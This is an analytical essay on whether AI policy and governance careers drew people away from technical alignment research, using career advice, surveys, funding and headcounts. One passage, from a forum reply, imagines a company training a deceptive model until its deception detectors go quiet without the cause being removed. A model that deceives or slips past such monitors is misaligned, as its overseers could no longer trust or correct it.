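Alignment employers also compete little for specialists in computer hardware and information security, although these jobs are highly technical. *AI governance and strategy* says that people working on compute governance, the use of computing power to regulate AI, need support from technical people, especially those who know hardware. Coefficient Giving gave an engineer from a chip company such as Nvidia or TSMC as an example of the kind of person it hoped to bring into governance. Without a policy job, that engineer would probably have stayed in the chip industry.

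General policy research is a harder case. The work doesn't require a scientific degree, but GovAI and similar employers want people who reason well about unfamiliar problems, and some of those people have studied mathematics or computer science. GovAI says its fellowship takes 60 to 70 people twice a year and accepts about 0.5 per cent of applicants, which implies about 12,000 to 14,000 applications a round. GovAI could fill its places without the few applicants who might have been excellent at alignment, but an organisation that selects so strictly for ability may well choose them.

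The two fields compete most directly for people in technical governance research, particularly where researchers must work out what the question is before answering it. Clarke gave the example of asking how good decentralised AI training, which is spread over many separate computers, will get. Answering this takes technical knowledge, and deciding which version of the question matters to a government takes strategic judgement. Clarke found researchers with both especially undersupplied. Coefficient Giving's other examples included a machine-learning researcher who wanted to move into the technical side of governance, and the suggested work ranged from evaluations to AI control, which 80,000 Hours treats as technical safety research. Alignment might lose little if that person moved into evaluations or control, but it could lose a capable researcher if they moved into writing policy proposals.

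The average policy job probably competed more with alignment research in 2017 than it does now. Brundage thought then that strategic research would do more good than advocacy, because there were few good proposals to advocate, and he urged people with research experience to consider strategic research. His nearly complete list of places doing long-term policy research had eight entries, and four of them (DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and a pair of Cambridge centres) also had people working on technical safety. With so few employers, a student drawn to long-term AI policy was often choosing between two kinds of research, sometimes at the same organization. A student in 2026 can also choose among congressional offices, state governments, advocacy groups and AI companies' policy teams, and many of those jobs would suit few alignment researchers.

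## The case that policy was the more neglected field

Some people accept that policy careers drew away a few would-be alignment researchers but think those researchers chose well. They argue that the two fields mattered about equally and that far fewer people worked on policy, so someone who could do either job would usually add more in policy.

### Equal importance, fewer people

In his 2017 guide for 80,000 Hours, Brundage wrote that technical safety research had grown dramatically over the previous few years and that policy was "just as important and has become relatively more neglected". People could work out how to control an advanced AI system and still bring on a disaster, for instance through an arms race. He also thought the work was urgent because solutions could take a long time to put into effect, some questions would be easier to settle before powerful groups had fixed interests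 in the answers, and nobody could rule out sudden advances.

In *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised July 2023), 80,000 Hours later argued that the US government would probably influence how advanced AI develops and that very few officials had the relevant expertise. It said it had talked to three senior US officials, three federal science and technology employees, three congressional staffers, several people who had advised government from outside, and scientists at leading AI labs. Most of them had first-hand experience of government, but people who have built careers there may overrate what such careers achieve.

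80,000 Hours thought US policy on advanced AI was neglected in three ways. Few people worked on the dangers of advanced AI for the size of the problem. Those who did had historically concentrated on technical solutions. And within AI policy, governments such as those of the US and China had fewer suitable people than the leading AI companies. Only the second claim favours policy over alignment research, since a general shortage of people is just as good a reason to become an alignment researcher.

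80,000 Hours also estimated that about 200 people should prepare for this work. It thought at least 20 senior offices in the US government would deal with advanced AI, and that each should have someone who understood the subject. If a typical entrant has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a senior post, filling those posts would take about 200 entrants. The 10 per cent is a guess, and at 5 per cent the answer would be 400. 80,000 Hours pointed out that such targets ignore what else those people could have done. The estimate therefore can't show whether any of the 200 should have come from alignment research.

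The case also requires that individual officials can change things. 80,000 Hours divided the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year among the roughly 12,000 most senior officials and political appointees, and got $142 million each. It called this an upper bound on their average influence, because the same money is counted several times and superiors limit what each person can do with it. Most of the mid-level and senior employees it interviewed could describe having had a large positive impact, though 80,000 Hours couldn't check their stories. They said they had stopped harmful policies more often than they had started good ones.

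### Objections from 80,000 Hours itself

80,000 Hours thought the median person in AI policy would have little social impact. To have a large impact, someone would need to hold the right post when an important decision came up and recognise the right choice, and the decision would need to have lasting consequences. 80,000 Hours thought this combination unlikely, but recommended the career because the effect could be enormous. Someone who doubts such long shots has a reason to prefer alignment research only if they think its chances are better.

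Some of the most important decisions would need agreement between countries, and such agreements have a mixed record. Governments have discussed limits on carbon emissions for about three decades, and emissions have kept rising. The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, led to deep cuts in the gases that damage the ozone layer, but those gases mattered much less to the economy and were cheaper to replace. 80,000 Hours thought AI might be easier to deal with than carbon if only a few companies or states could build the most advanced systems. It added that a person contributes most when their help could decide whether a problem gets solved, and little when the problem is hopeless or likely to solve itself.

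Government officials can take a long time to reach influential posts and spend most of that time on subjects other than AI. An appointee of one party may find it harder to work for the other. 80,000 Hours admitted that it didn't know how much a concern for AI's long-term effects would help someone make better decisions than a typical talented official. This seriously weakens the case for sending people from a small community into government, because much of their advantage was supposed to come from that concern.

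The revised article was more cautious about recommending government careers to people who might have become alignment researchers. 80,000 Hours told readers who could get into a top-ten computer science PhD programme to consider safety engineering or research, though it thought those who also had the skills for government could be very valuable there. It also preferred policy jobs at leading AI companies to similarly senior ones in Washington. A reader who could get into such a programme and followed this advice would probably not have chosen a government career.

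### Flynn's warning

A shortage of people is a reason to join a field only if new people can contribute to it. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (September 2017), published a few months after Brundage's guide, Carrick Flynn warned that most newcomers to AI strategy, even extremely talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly in the near term. Flynn managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had been the institute's main recruiter for over a year.

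He blamed a shortage of what he called disentanglement research, which turns large, ill-defined questions into narrower ones that other researchers can answer. Ben Garfinkel supplied an example for the post's notes, asking how advanced AI could plausibly develop and how the policy implications of each path differ. AI might improve gradually, as industrial technology did, or jump suddenly from roughly its present level to well beyond human ability. Garfinkel wrote that until somebody had sorted out the possibilities, it would be hard to say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C.

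Flynn thought few people could do this work and that other talents didn't reliably predict who could. He had tried it and failed, and had watched much more capable people struggle. The only good sign he knew of was that a person had already done it well.

Flynn thought that while these questions stayed open, policy workers mostly had nothing to implement. Nobody knew whether tighter intellectual property law for machine learning, a national AI lab or strict liability for AI accidents would be desirable, and a bad law or an arms race would be hard to reverse. He thought people could safely make only three or four recommendations to governments at that point, and one of them was to fund technical safety research.

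Flynn asked proven disentanglers to get in touch, along with specialists in subjects such as Chinese politics, international relations, forecasting and law. He told most other people to build their skills, perhaps at graduate school, and to seek influential positions, especially in the US federal government. He said they should be ready to move quickly once the direction became clear. He also wanted managers and administrators immediately, because his institute had four operations posts to fill and other groups had similar shortages.

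If Flynn was right, the small number of policy researchers in 2017 was a poor guide to how much an extra one could do. Institutions that couldn't use most newcomers also can't have taken many people from alignment research. But his advice to wait could also have kept people out of alignment research, since a mathematician who spent five years on a law degree and a junior government job wasn't working on alignment any more than one who wrote policy papers.

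The few people he wanted most also resembled theoretical alignment researchers. When a reader asked which disciplines came closest to disentanglement research, the answer was very good analytic philosophy, with similarities to the work of mathematicians and theoretical physicists. Any early drain into policy research was therefore probably a handful of people, but it could have included some whom alignment research badly needed.

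Readers doubted that waiting was wise. One, who described having an inside view of policymaking, noted that China had just published a national AI strategy and that Washington think tanks were hiring. This reader argued that if AI strategists held back, officials would make policy anyway, with less thought, and other advisers would gain the influence. Another doubted that the bottleneck would ever clear, and suggested trying policies and learning from the results. A third thought more experience was needed. Ten clever effective altruists theorising about the medical establishment, this reader said, would produce nonsense that an insider could refute in minutes, and the same might be true of governments and AI companies. This argument favours entering government early to learn, but it doesn't show which proposals to push.

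Flynn later marked the post "No longer endorsed" without giving a reason, so he may have decided that the advice was wrong in 2017 or only that it had become outdated. The bottleneck he described lasted for some years. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, a grant-maker wrote in July 2021 that it was still hard to know which intermediate goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome, and that the few that seemed clearly worthwhile included particular lines of alignment research. Career advisers also warned that year that, until recently, newcomers had found it very hard to get a policy research post unless they could quickly join the top 30 or so people in the field.

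80,000 Hours now gives quite different advice. In its current guide to government work, it tells readers that putting ideas into effect is often a bigger bottleneck than finding good ones. In *The US AI policy landscape*, published in November 2025, it still recommends building expertise and connections early, because chances to change policy can open without warning. Its examples include the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

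### From neglect to the odds of success

By 2025, on the estimates given earlier, governance and other non-technical work had nearly as many full-time equivalents as technical safety. As the gap narrowed, supporters of policy work relied less on the field's small size and argued instead that policy had become the more promising way to reduce the danger from AI.

In *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024), 80,000 Hours moved governance and policy back above technical safety research in its list of career paths, the order it had used in 2018. The first reason it gave was that many experts had become excited about technical governance. This argument bears more directly on the talent drain than the 2019 one did, because it appeals to people who might otherwise do safety research.

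A donor who had long worried about AI went further in *where i am donating in 2024* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The donor had once been more pessimistic about policy than about technical research, but now thought there was an 80 per cent chance that policy was more promising. To the donor, alignment researchers didn't seem on course to finish in time, while concern about AI killing everyone had become fairly mainstream. Many people had also supported SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most advanced models, before the governor vetoed it.

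The donor compared a donation to a vote, which changes the result only when it breaks a tie. Suppose solving alignment will cost *C* dollars and everyone else will spend *S*. An extra donation of *d* makes the difference only if *S* is less than *C* and *S* + *d* is at least *C*. The donor's median guesses were $100 billion for the cost and $1 billion for the spending. If those guesses were precise, the donation would almost certainly be wasted. But they were very uncertain, so there was some chance that the true cost and spending were close, and one could use a quantitative model to compare that chance with the prospects of policy.

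Using inputs they called made-up, the donor estimated that money for policy did about three times as much good as money for research. The ratio rose above 1,000 with somewhat more pessimistic inputs and fell below one with close to an even chance of solving alignment without government intervention. The result depends heavily on how hard alignment is, which experts disagree about. Levin's reversal in 2023 also came from a change in his view of what each kind of work could achieve.

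The donor claimed no expertise in AI and had chosen policy before building the model, but would have reconsidered if the model couldn't be made to fit. The comparison with a vote also treats alignment as either solved or unsolved, so the model undervalues research if partial progress makes AI systems somewhat safer. A threefold advantage per dollar doesn't carry over to careers, because a gifted experimenter may be far more than three times as useful in alignment research as in a legislator's office.

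### Is governance still short of attention?

In 2025, two contributors to LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use, asked why governance and outreach still got so little attention there. They argued that governance could give technical researchers more time and that governments would have problems to solve even if the technical work succeeded. One such problem was gradual disempowerment, in which companies and public institutions hand more and more work to AI systems until people no longer control the economy or the state. The two also noted that MIRI, long a centre of technical research, had turned to public outreach.

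Those who argued that sceptics had underrated politics cited the campaign group ControlAI. Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture reported that ControlAI sent unsolicited emails to members of both houses of the British Parliament and obtained 60 meetings. Twenty of the people it met signed a statement that took the risk of extinction from AI seriously. AI safety people were very surprised when Alfour told them this, because the group had started without political contacts.

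One in three is a good result for a campaign without contacts, and evidence against the view that politicians won't listen. But that rate covers only people who had agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more receptive than those who ignored the emails. Signing a statement is also much easier than voting for a law that an industry opposes. The figures show that a small group could get a hearing with few resources, but not how much a hundred more advocates would achieve.

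Other users disputed that the forum neglected governance. One sorted its recent AI posts and judged 34 per cent clearly relevant to governance and another 12 per cent possibly relevant. A reader who counted more strictly from the titles of the same posts got 12 to 15 per cent. Post counts are a poor measure of how many people work in a field. One commenter suggested that many of the most competent people had already moved into governance or outreach and had less reason to write for the forum. If true, this would mean policy had taken able people, though nobody gave names or numbers. Another commenter thought the trouble was that very few technical people would reconsider their careers, or knew how to, and that advanced training in governance was scarce.

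Another objection was that alignment might be easier than the call for outreach implied. One commenter argued that researchers could probably stop AI systems from deceiving people, and could then ask an honest system whether it was dangerous. The reply described a company that puts speed first and spends 1 to 10 per cent of its resources on safety. When its deception detectors keep going off, the staff find training methods that quiet the detectors without removing the cause, and they carry on using the model. In that scenario the researchers' method was sound but the company misused it, so better research alone wouldn't have helped.

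### Companies' own reasons to pay for alignment

That story illustrates Locke_USA's point that alignment methods help only if developers adopt them. The best counter-argument, which Levin had heard from a policy sceptic, is that companies will adopt an affordable method for their own reasons. Several companies already pay for alignment research, whereas advocates of regulation would have to out-lobby an industry that is raising hundreds of billions of dollars.

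A commenter argued that policy was the more neglected field in a discussion of *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of LessWrong posts by a campaigner who was also raising money for his own organisation. The campaigner agreed that industry would adopt most good technical safety ideas soon after people invented them. He estimated that governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed because policy ideas have almost no chance of becoming law unless someone campaigns for them.

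Whether companies adopt a safety method probably depends on how much it raises the cost or reduces the performance of their systems. If the effect is small, companies may adopt it out of self-interest. If the method makes a system slower or weaker, a careful company risks losing customers to a careless one, and a rule that binds both removes that disadvantage. 80,000 Hours was referring to this kind of competition when it warned of a race to the bottom on safety. Policy matters more when these drawbacks are large, but alignment researchers can also help by reducing them.

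Corporate funding also affects how much alignment research would lose if someone left for policy. An alignment researcher's work is worth more if companies will use the results. But if companies will also pay for the research, they may be able to hire someone else to do it, whereas no company has the same reason to hire an advocate for laws that would restrain it. The strength of this argument depends on whether good replacements exist and whether companies pay for the kinds of alignment research that matter most.

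The commenter who set out the companies' incentives still wanted people to pursue both approaches. He thought that money could move easily between alignment research and advocacy, but that few people were suited to both. If that is right, and policy now mainly lacks advocates, recruiting them would draw few people away from alignment research.

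## Whether career advice and funding steered people toward policy

Advisers and funders can have caused a talent drain only if they persuaded people who might have done alignment research to work on policy instead. Each year from 2017 to 2019, leaders in effective altruism said the movement needed policy experts more than machine-learning experts. But 80,000 Hours strongly recommended technical research throughout, and what it has published about its own influence contains little evidence that it turned would-be alignment researchers into policy workers.

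### What leaders thought the movement lacked

80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people in 2017, most of them at a meeting of effective altruist leaders in Oakland that August. Five worked at Open Philanthropy, three at the Future of Humanity Institute, two at MIRI and three at 80,000 Hours. Respondents named the skills they wanted more of in the community as a whole and the skills their own organisations needed. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports that government and policy experts scored 23 for the community and machine-learning experts 14. For the respondents' own organisations, machine learning scored higher, with 9 to policy's 6.

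The answers differ partly because of where the respondents worked. Most of their organisations did research, evaluated charities or built up the movement, and had little use for someone who knew how a federal agency works. The leaders were naming people for other organisations to hire, and they knew less about those organisations' needs than about their own vacancies. But very few organisations in 2017 could have reported a vacancy for a specialist in long-term AI policy, so a survey of vacancies alone would have missed any real need for one.

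In June 2018, 80,000 Hours asked again and got answers from 37 people, about two-thirds of those it invited (*What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism*, 2018). Respondents could pick up to six types of talent that effective altruism as a whole would need more of over the next five years, and up to six for their own organisation. Policy experts again scored 23 for the community, while machine learning rose from 14 to 19. For respondents' own organisations, policy scored 7 and machine learning 11, so both totalled 30. The rise in machine learning may reflect who answered, since DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic alignment group, each had one respondent in 2018 and none of them appeared by name in the 2017 sample.

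80,000 Hours said it didn't know what the 23 votes for policy meant. Respondents might have wanted members of the community to enter government, work on policy at outside organisations, or found new ones. They were also voting for expertise, which the community could have gained by recruiting lawyers and officials who had never considered alignment research.

In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which organised the leaders' meeting, asked 56 people the same question, and 33 answered. Rethink Charity, which reported on the movement's annual membership survey, calculated that policy expertise received 12.9 per cent of all the choices leaders made for the community, and machine learning about 7 per cent. The percentages are small because each leader could pick six skills. In 2018, 23 of at most 37 people chose policy, which gave it the same 12.9 per cent share, while machine learning had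 10.7 per cent. Leaders' demand for machine learning therefore seems to have fallen while their demand for policy expertise held steady, but the 2019 list had two new options, and the fall probably amounts to about half a dozen votes.

Many of the same people answered the survey in more than one year, which makes the agreement between the three years less significant. Respondents also included staff of 80,000 Hours and its main funder, Open Philanthropy, who together made up nine of the 33 respondents in 2019. 80,000 Hours said the results helped to inform its career recommendations, so those recommendations drew partly on its own staff's views. The surveys are good evidence of what influential people in the movement believed, but much weaker evidence of what alignment or policy needed.

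The most recent of these surveys, from 2024, shows a similar preference. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who run and fund the movement's central organisations. They rated how valuable it would be to recruit for each skill across the movement over the next five years, on a scale from 1 to 7. Leadership and strategy scored highest at 6.8 and philosophical training lowest at 3.0. Government and policy expertise was among the most valued skills, and respondents disagreed about it less than about most others. A wide variety of technical skills scored lower. Respondents had half an hour for the whole questionnaire. The organisers had chosen attendees with a particular focus on decisions about funding and the movement's public image, so few of them can have had a close view of what alignment teams lacked.

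### What leaders would pay for a recruit

On a scale from 0 to 4, the 2018 respondents rated their organisations' shortage of talent at 2.8 and their shortage of money at 1.5. 80,000 Hours also asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add one more person to the community who could get a particular job, and 18 people answered.

| Person added to the community | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
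|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute | $190,000 | $1.43m | $3.95m | $10m |
| Senior security official in the US government, working on AI | $450,000 | $2.5m | $11.83m | $21.5m |
| Technical safety researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI | $350,000 | $2.5m | $3.29m | $8.2m |
| Policy researcher on biological risks at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $250,000 | $950,000 | $1.6m | $3.8m |
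| Chinese-speaking graduate about to study public policy in China | $70,000 | $1m | $2.13m | $5.9m |

The published table doesn't label the row for the government official, but the row's position matches the order of the question. The median respondent valued that official and the technical researcher equally. The official's mean is more than three times higher because a few respondents gave very large figures. AI strategy research, the policy work most like alignment research, had a much lower median value than technical research.

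A student choosing a career in 2018 had no guarantee of becoming a senior security official. 80,000 Hours later guessed that a typical entrant has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a senior post, which would reduce even the mean of $11.83 million to about $1.2 million per entrant. The student would have to discount the figure for technical research too, since most people who set out to work at DeepMind or MIRI don't get there. On these numbers, someone with a good chance of a technical post had no clear reason to prefer government.

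80,000 Hours warned that the leaders' answers depended heavily on what they thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. The question was also about adding someone who would not otherwise have been in the community, so a leader might have paid $2.5 million for a new official and nothing to turn an alignment researcher into one.

### How 80,000 Hours ordered the two careers

Brundage's 2017 guide treated AI policy and technical research as equally important. 80,000 Hours put policy first in its 2018 list of priority paths, though it didn't say that the order was a ranking. It told readers to choose the problems they thought most pressing, work out what was holding back progress, and focus on the careers that suited them best. It called all ten paths extremely competitive, but worth testing for anyone with a chance of being a good fit.

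80,000 Hours later ranked technical research first, but in August 2024 it moved governance and policy back to the top. Its reasons included experts' growing interest in technical governance, a particularly large increase in governance jobs, governments that seemed more ready to act, and industry campaigns against regulation. It also knew of many people with technical talent and good track records who were already choosing governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there.

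80,000 Hours' reason for changing its ranking means that some of the people most wanted in alignment research had already moved into policy. They may have responded to its earlier advice, to the jobs, or to the same events that changed its mind. The new ranking could have encouraged others to follow, since 80,000 Hours had more than 400,000 newsletter subscribers by the end of 2023. But in the same announcement it called technical research "extremely valuable" and said it would easily be many people's best option. It also thought the boundary between the fields was blurry and that some kinds of work could belong to either.

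80,000 Hours recalled that when it first recommended AI governance, very few jobs dealt with the most important problems, and the work was mostly researching new ideas. Its early advice could therefore have moved only a few people directly into governance jobs, but it could have moved more into degrees and junior government posts meant to lead to them.

As of June 2026, 80,000 Hours no longer ranks careers in a single order. Its *Top career paths* lists more than 20 and tells readers to choose from the high-impact options according to fit. It marks six as a "key bottleneck": building up the AI safety field, grantmaking, preventing pandemics, US electoral politics, helping organisations grow, and technical governance. It does not mark AI safety technical research, AI policy research, congressional staffing or AI policy jobs in the US government. So 80,000 Hours no longer favours policy in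 general over alignment, but it favours technical governance, where employers are most likely to want the same people as alignment teams. The advice could therefore draw more talent from alignment per person it steers than it did in 2018, although alignment research now has far more people and each loss would matter less.

### What the main funder encouraged

Grants could have drawn people into policy even if nobody followed the career advice, because they can create new jobs. Open Philanthropy funded both alignment research and policy work, with grants to OpenAI in 2017 and to CSET in 2019. The earliest funding did not lean towards policy. AI Impacts figures show that strategy budgets grew much more slowly than total AI safety spending in 2016. The CSET grant supported policy jobs in Washington, but the people who took them wouldn't necessarily have done alignment research otherwise.

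Total grants to policy and to alignment research would be a poor guide to how strongly funding drew individuals to either field. Technical groups need computing power and engineers who could earn high salaries in industry, so a million dollars probably pays for fewer people at a technical group than at a think tank.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, published a list of especially valuable jobs on his blog, Cold Takes. It begins with research and engineering on AI safety. Government and government-facing think tanks come fourth, after information security and other jobs at AI companies. The list describes technical research as work for people with technical ability, and government as suitable for generalists but probably slow to have an impact. It would have given readers with strong technical skills a reason to choose alignment.

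By 2024 Open Philanthropy was also looking for technical people to work on governance. In its August announcement, 80,000 Hours directed readers to an Open Philanthropy post whose examples of promising recruits included a machine-learning researcher who wanted to move into governance. The main adviser and the main funder were both encouraging the kind of move that people worry drains talent from alignment research, although the researcher in the example already wanted to make it.

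### Did the advice change what people did?

Many people say that it did. In the 2019 EA Survey, Rethink Charity found that 1,025 respondents (51 per cent) had changed their career plans because of effective altruist principles. According to 80,000 Hours (2025), 59 per cent of respondents to the 2024 survey named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved in the movement, and 34 per cent named it when asked what had most influenced their ability to do good. Only personal connections were named more often in answer to the second question.

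These figures come from people close enough to the movement to fill in its survey, and they don't show which careers people left or entered. Someone who left a bank for alignment research and someone who left alignment research for a congressional office would both count as having changed plans.

In the notes to its December 2018 review, 80,000 Hours came closer to measuring which way it steered people. Its staff counted a "significant plan change" when someone said they had shifted their career plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. Staff scored each change at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, or gave it a negative score, based on how likely it was to have happened anyway and how much good it added. Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI typically scored 100, while starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety, or taking an entry-level policy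 job, typically scored 10.

The applicants the advisers most wanted to help might also have been good candidates for alignment research. The advisers singled out roughly the top fifth of applicants, judged by their chances of entering a priority path, their commitment to social impact and how much advice could help them. A typical applicant in this group had studied a quantitative subject at a top-20 university, had become interested in AI safety through the website, and wanted help entering the field. If an adviser steered such a person towards policy, alignment research could have lost a good recruit.

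The best evidence that career advice changed how many people headed for alignment comes from 2018, when 80,000 Hours raised its bar for recommending technical AI research and reported that fewer people changed their plans in that direction as a result. It didn't say where the discouraged people went. Some may have chosen policy, but others may have stayed in software or academic research. 80,000 Hours judged that the higher bar mainly put off weaker candidates. Discouraging them could still have done harm if Levin was right that alignment needs many good engineers as well as a few exceptional researchers, but that harm would have come from the advice about alignment, not the advice about policy.

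80,000 Hours wrote up four new cases in those notes, and they show how differently people can arrive at their jobs:

- Caleb W was already advising the New Zealand government on housing and transport when he asked for help. He went on to a security studies degree at Georgetown, with the aim of entering US policy. He put the chance that he would have been on that path without 80,000 Hours at less than 50 per cent, and thought he would otherwise have been studying strategy in New Zealand or still working in its government.
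- Carina Prunkl, who had a doctorate in the philosophy of quantum mechanics, had planned an academic career in the philosophy of physics. After reading 80,000 Hours and talking to an adviser she joined the Future of Humanity Institute to work on the ethics and governance of AI.
- Zac Kenton was studying for a doctorate in theoretical physics when he read the career guide. He left it, worked as a data scientist, and became a machine-learning researcher at Oxford after the advisers introduced him to AI safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish.
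- Habiba Islam had trained as a barrister and worked as a consultant before she took an administrative job that served two Oxford research institutes.

None of the four had been heading for alignment research. Of those who went into policy work, only Prunkl might plausibly have been a loss to alignment research, since Flynn's colleagues thought the hardest strategic research resembled analytic philosophy and theoretical physics. But without the advice she would probably have stayed in academic philosophy. The advice brought Kenton, who had similar training, into alignment. 80,000 Hours chose these cases as examples of its success, and would have had little reason to write up someone it had talked out of a promising research career.

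### Why people's own accounts are weak evidence

A person who says 80,000 Hours changed their career is guessing what they would have done without it. Caleb W's estimate of less than 50 per cent could mean 45 per cent or 5 per cent, and he had no way to check it. People may also credit an adviser out of gratitude, especially when the adviser is asking the question. Those who got nothing from the advice have little reason to reply.

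Most career changes also have several causes. 80,000 Hours said that people typically read its material for several years before making a highly rated change, and that almost none of the most valuable changes happened without personal contact with its staff or others in the movement. A friend, a fellowship and a job offer could each have been necessary for the same decision.

80,000 Hours used an example to show why credit for a career change is hard to assign. In it, one group spends 49 hours helping Sally change career, another spends one hour, and she needs both. The change is worth 50 units of good. Each group can truthfully say that Sally would not have changed without it, so each can claim all 50 units, for a total of 100. If either group's help alone would have been enough, neither can claim any credit, even though Sally changed career because of the help she got.

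The same difficulty applies to blame for a talent drain. A student might go into policy because of an article, a grant and a friend's encouragement. If all three were necessary, a critic could count the same loss three times. If any one would have been enough, removing only one would have changed nothing. Advisers and funders often said similar things in these years, so some people would probably have heard the case for policy even if 80,000 Hours had never made it.

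Rethink Charity found that people who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours were more likely to have applied for a job at an effective altruist organisation, after allowing for education, age and several other differences. But 80,000 Hours favoured applicants for coaching who already seemed likely to enter a priority path, so they may have applied for these jobs even without it.

Koehler of 80,000 Hours wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the organisation's impact estimates were "only very rough" and that it didn't put much weight on them. She said it was hard to measure accurately what people would otherwise have done and how many people respond.

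Job counts are firmer, since a person either took a job or didn't. 80,000 Hours (2025) knew of 142 people who found a position through its job board in 2024, and thought the true number might be up to three times as high. After restarting its headhunting service in 2023, it also ran 491 searches for employers and knew of 24 placements on which the searches had some effect. These figures cover all causes, including global health as well as AI. The estimated AI safety workforce, technical and non-technical together, grew by about 230 full-time equivalents a year between 2022 and 2025. If even half of the 142 had gone into AI safety and governance, the job board would have been a substantial route into a small field. But a job board mostly helps people who are already looking, and many of them might have found the same vacancy elsewhere.

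80,000 Hours could get better evidence by comparing the applicants it only just accepted for advice with those it only just rejected. The two groups should have been much alike beforehand, so a difference in how many later went into policy or alignment would probably be due to the advice. In 2024 it received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls. Outsiders would struggle to make this comparison. When a reader asked for more detail on its cost-effectiveness, 80,000 Hours replied that much of the data it used contained personal details or came from analyses by others that it couldn't share.

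## Where people went as the two fields grew

If policy careers had drawn many people away from alignment research, technical safety might have stopped growing while policy expanded, and people trained as alignment researchers would be working in policy jobs. Headcounts are too rough to show whether this happened, and the most frequently quoted figures exaggerate how fast policy caught up. Career records are a little better, and they show few people moving from technical work into policy.

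### Counting the two fields

The headcounts that people usually cite come from Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which estimates that technical workers grew from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025 while non-technical workers grew from 100 to 500, so the ratio of technical to non-technical workers fell from 3 to 1.2. At first sight, policy seems to have gained at alignment's expense.

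McAleese listed every organisation he could find and estimated how many of its staff worked on safety, using team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. He called the final number for each organisation an intuitive guess. To draw a graph back to 2010, he assumed that each organisation had always been its present size. The graph therefore gives Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, 30 safety researchers in every year, although the AI Impacts count was three or four at the end of 2016. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing such research anywhere in 2015. The graph showed about 50 for that year, and McAleese agreed that this was too high.

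His 2022 estimate used a shorter list than his 2025 one and sometimes counted more strictly. In the discussion of his 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, he settled on 5 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, because many of its fellows also worked elsewhere. In 2025 he counted 25 there, and a member of the centre's staff replied that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very advanced AI. The recount added 20 FTEs, equal to a fifth of his whole non-technical estimate for 2022.

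The 2025 tables allow a fairer comparison because McAleese recorded the year each organisation began. Organisations founded by the end of 2022 together have 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs.

| Count | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Technical per non-technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as estimated at the time | 300 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 2022, from the 2025 tables | 386 | 294 | 1.3 |
| 2025, from the 2025 tables | 604 | 489 | 1.2 |

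Counted this way, technical safety grew by 56 per cent and non-technical work by 66 per cent, and the ratio of technical to non-technical work barely changed. This method assigns each organisation its 2025 size in 2022, so it misses any growth within organisations that already existed. The true fall in the ratio probably lies between the two estimates. Much of the apparent move into policy came from recounting people who were already there.

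McAleese's growth rates support the same conclusion. He estimated that technical FTEs grew by 21 per cent a year and non-technical FTEs by about 30 per cent. If the non-technical field had grown by 30 per cent a year to reach 500 people in 2025, it would have had about 230 in 2022, more than twice his estimate at the time. The 30 per cent is only a rough average, because he fitted a straight line to the non-technical figures, which means the percentage growth changes each year.

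His figures also contain small inconsistencies, though these matter much less than the guesswork behind each estimate. He wrote that 49 non-technical organisations had 500 FTEs, but his table lists 45 with 489. The technical table gives a total of 645, but its rows add up to 629, including 25 at groups that had closed. A reader noticed that he had entered one organisation twice, and he promised to remove the duplicate.

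Several readers thought McAleese had counted too few people at AI companies. His total was 90 technical safety researchers, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. One reader thought DeepMind's team alone had more than 40. McAleese had included only teams that worked on safety full time, and he accepted that his count might be too low for companies that had grown quickly. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated for Bloomberg Opinion that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". A large airliner holds a few hundred people, so her estimate could be several times McAleese's, though she still found it alarming.

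The counts for universities have the same problem. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, not the 10 McAleese counted, and that he had left out several Chinese groups. Another reader noticed that McAleese always raised his estimates for past years when he revised them. If the pattern held, he was probably undercounting the present technical field by 50 to 100 per cent. But he also missed policy staff at AI companies, including all of Anthropic's, so it isn't clear which way a full count would move the ratio.

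### Why a falling ratio doesn't show a drain

Technical safety grew by about 300 FTEs between 2022 and 2025 on McAleese's headline figures, so policy careers did not shrink the field, though they could still have slowed its growth. The fall in the ratio of technical to policy workers does not show that they did, because the ratio would have fallen just as far if every new policy worker had been a lawyer or a campaigner with no interest in machine learning.

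Governments did some of the hiring. McAleese counted 50 non-technical FTEs at the European AI Office, 25 at the UK's AI Security Institute and 10 at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. None of these bodies existed in 2022, and their 85 FTEs make up about a fifth of the headline increase in non-technical work. Advocacy groups also hired, including Pause AI with 20 FTEs and ControlAI with 10. McAleese also counted 50 technical FTEs at the UK institute, twice its non-technical total.

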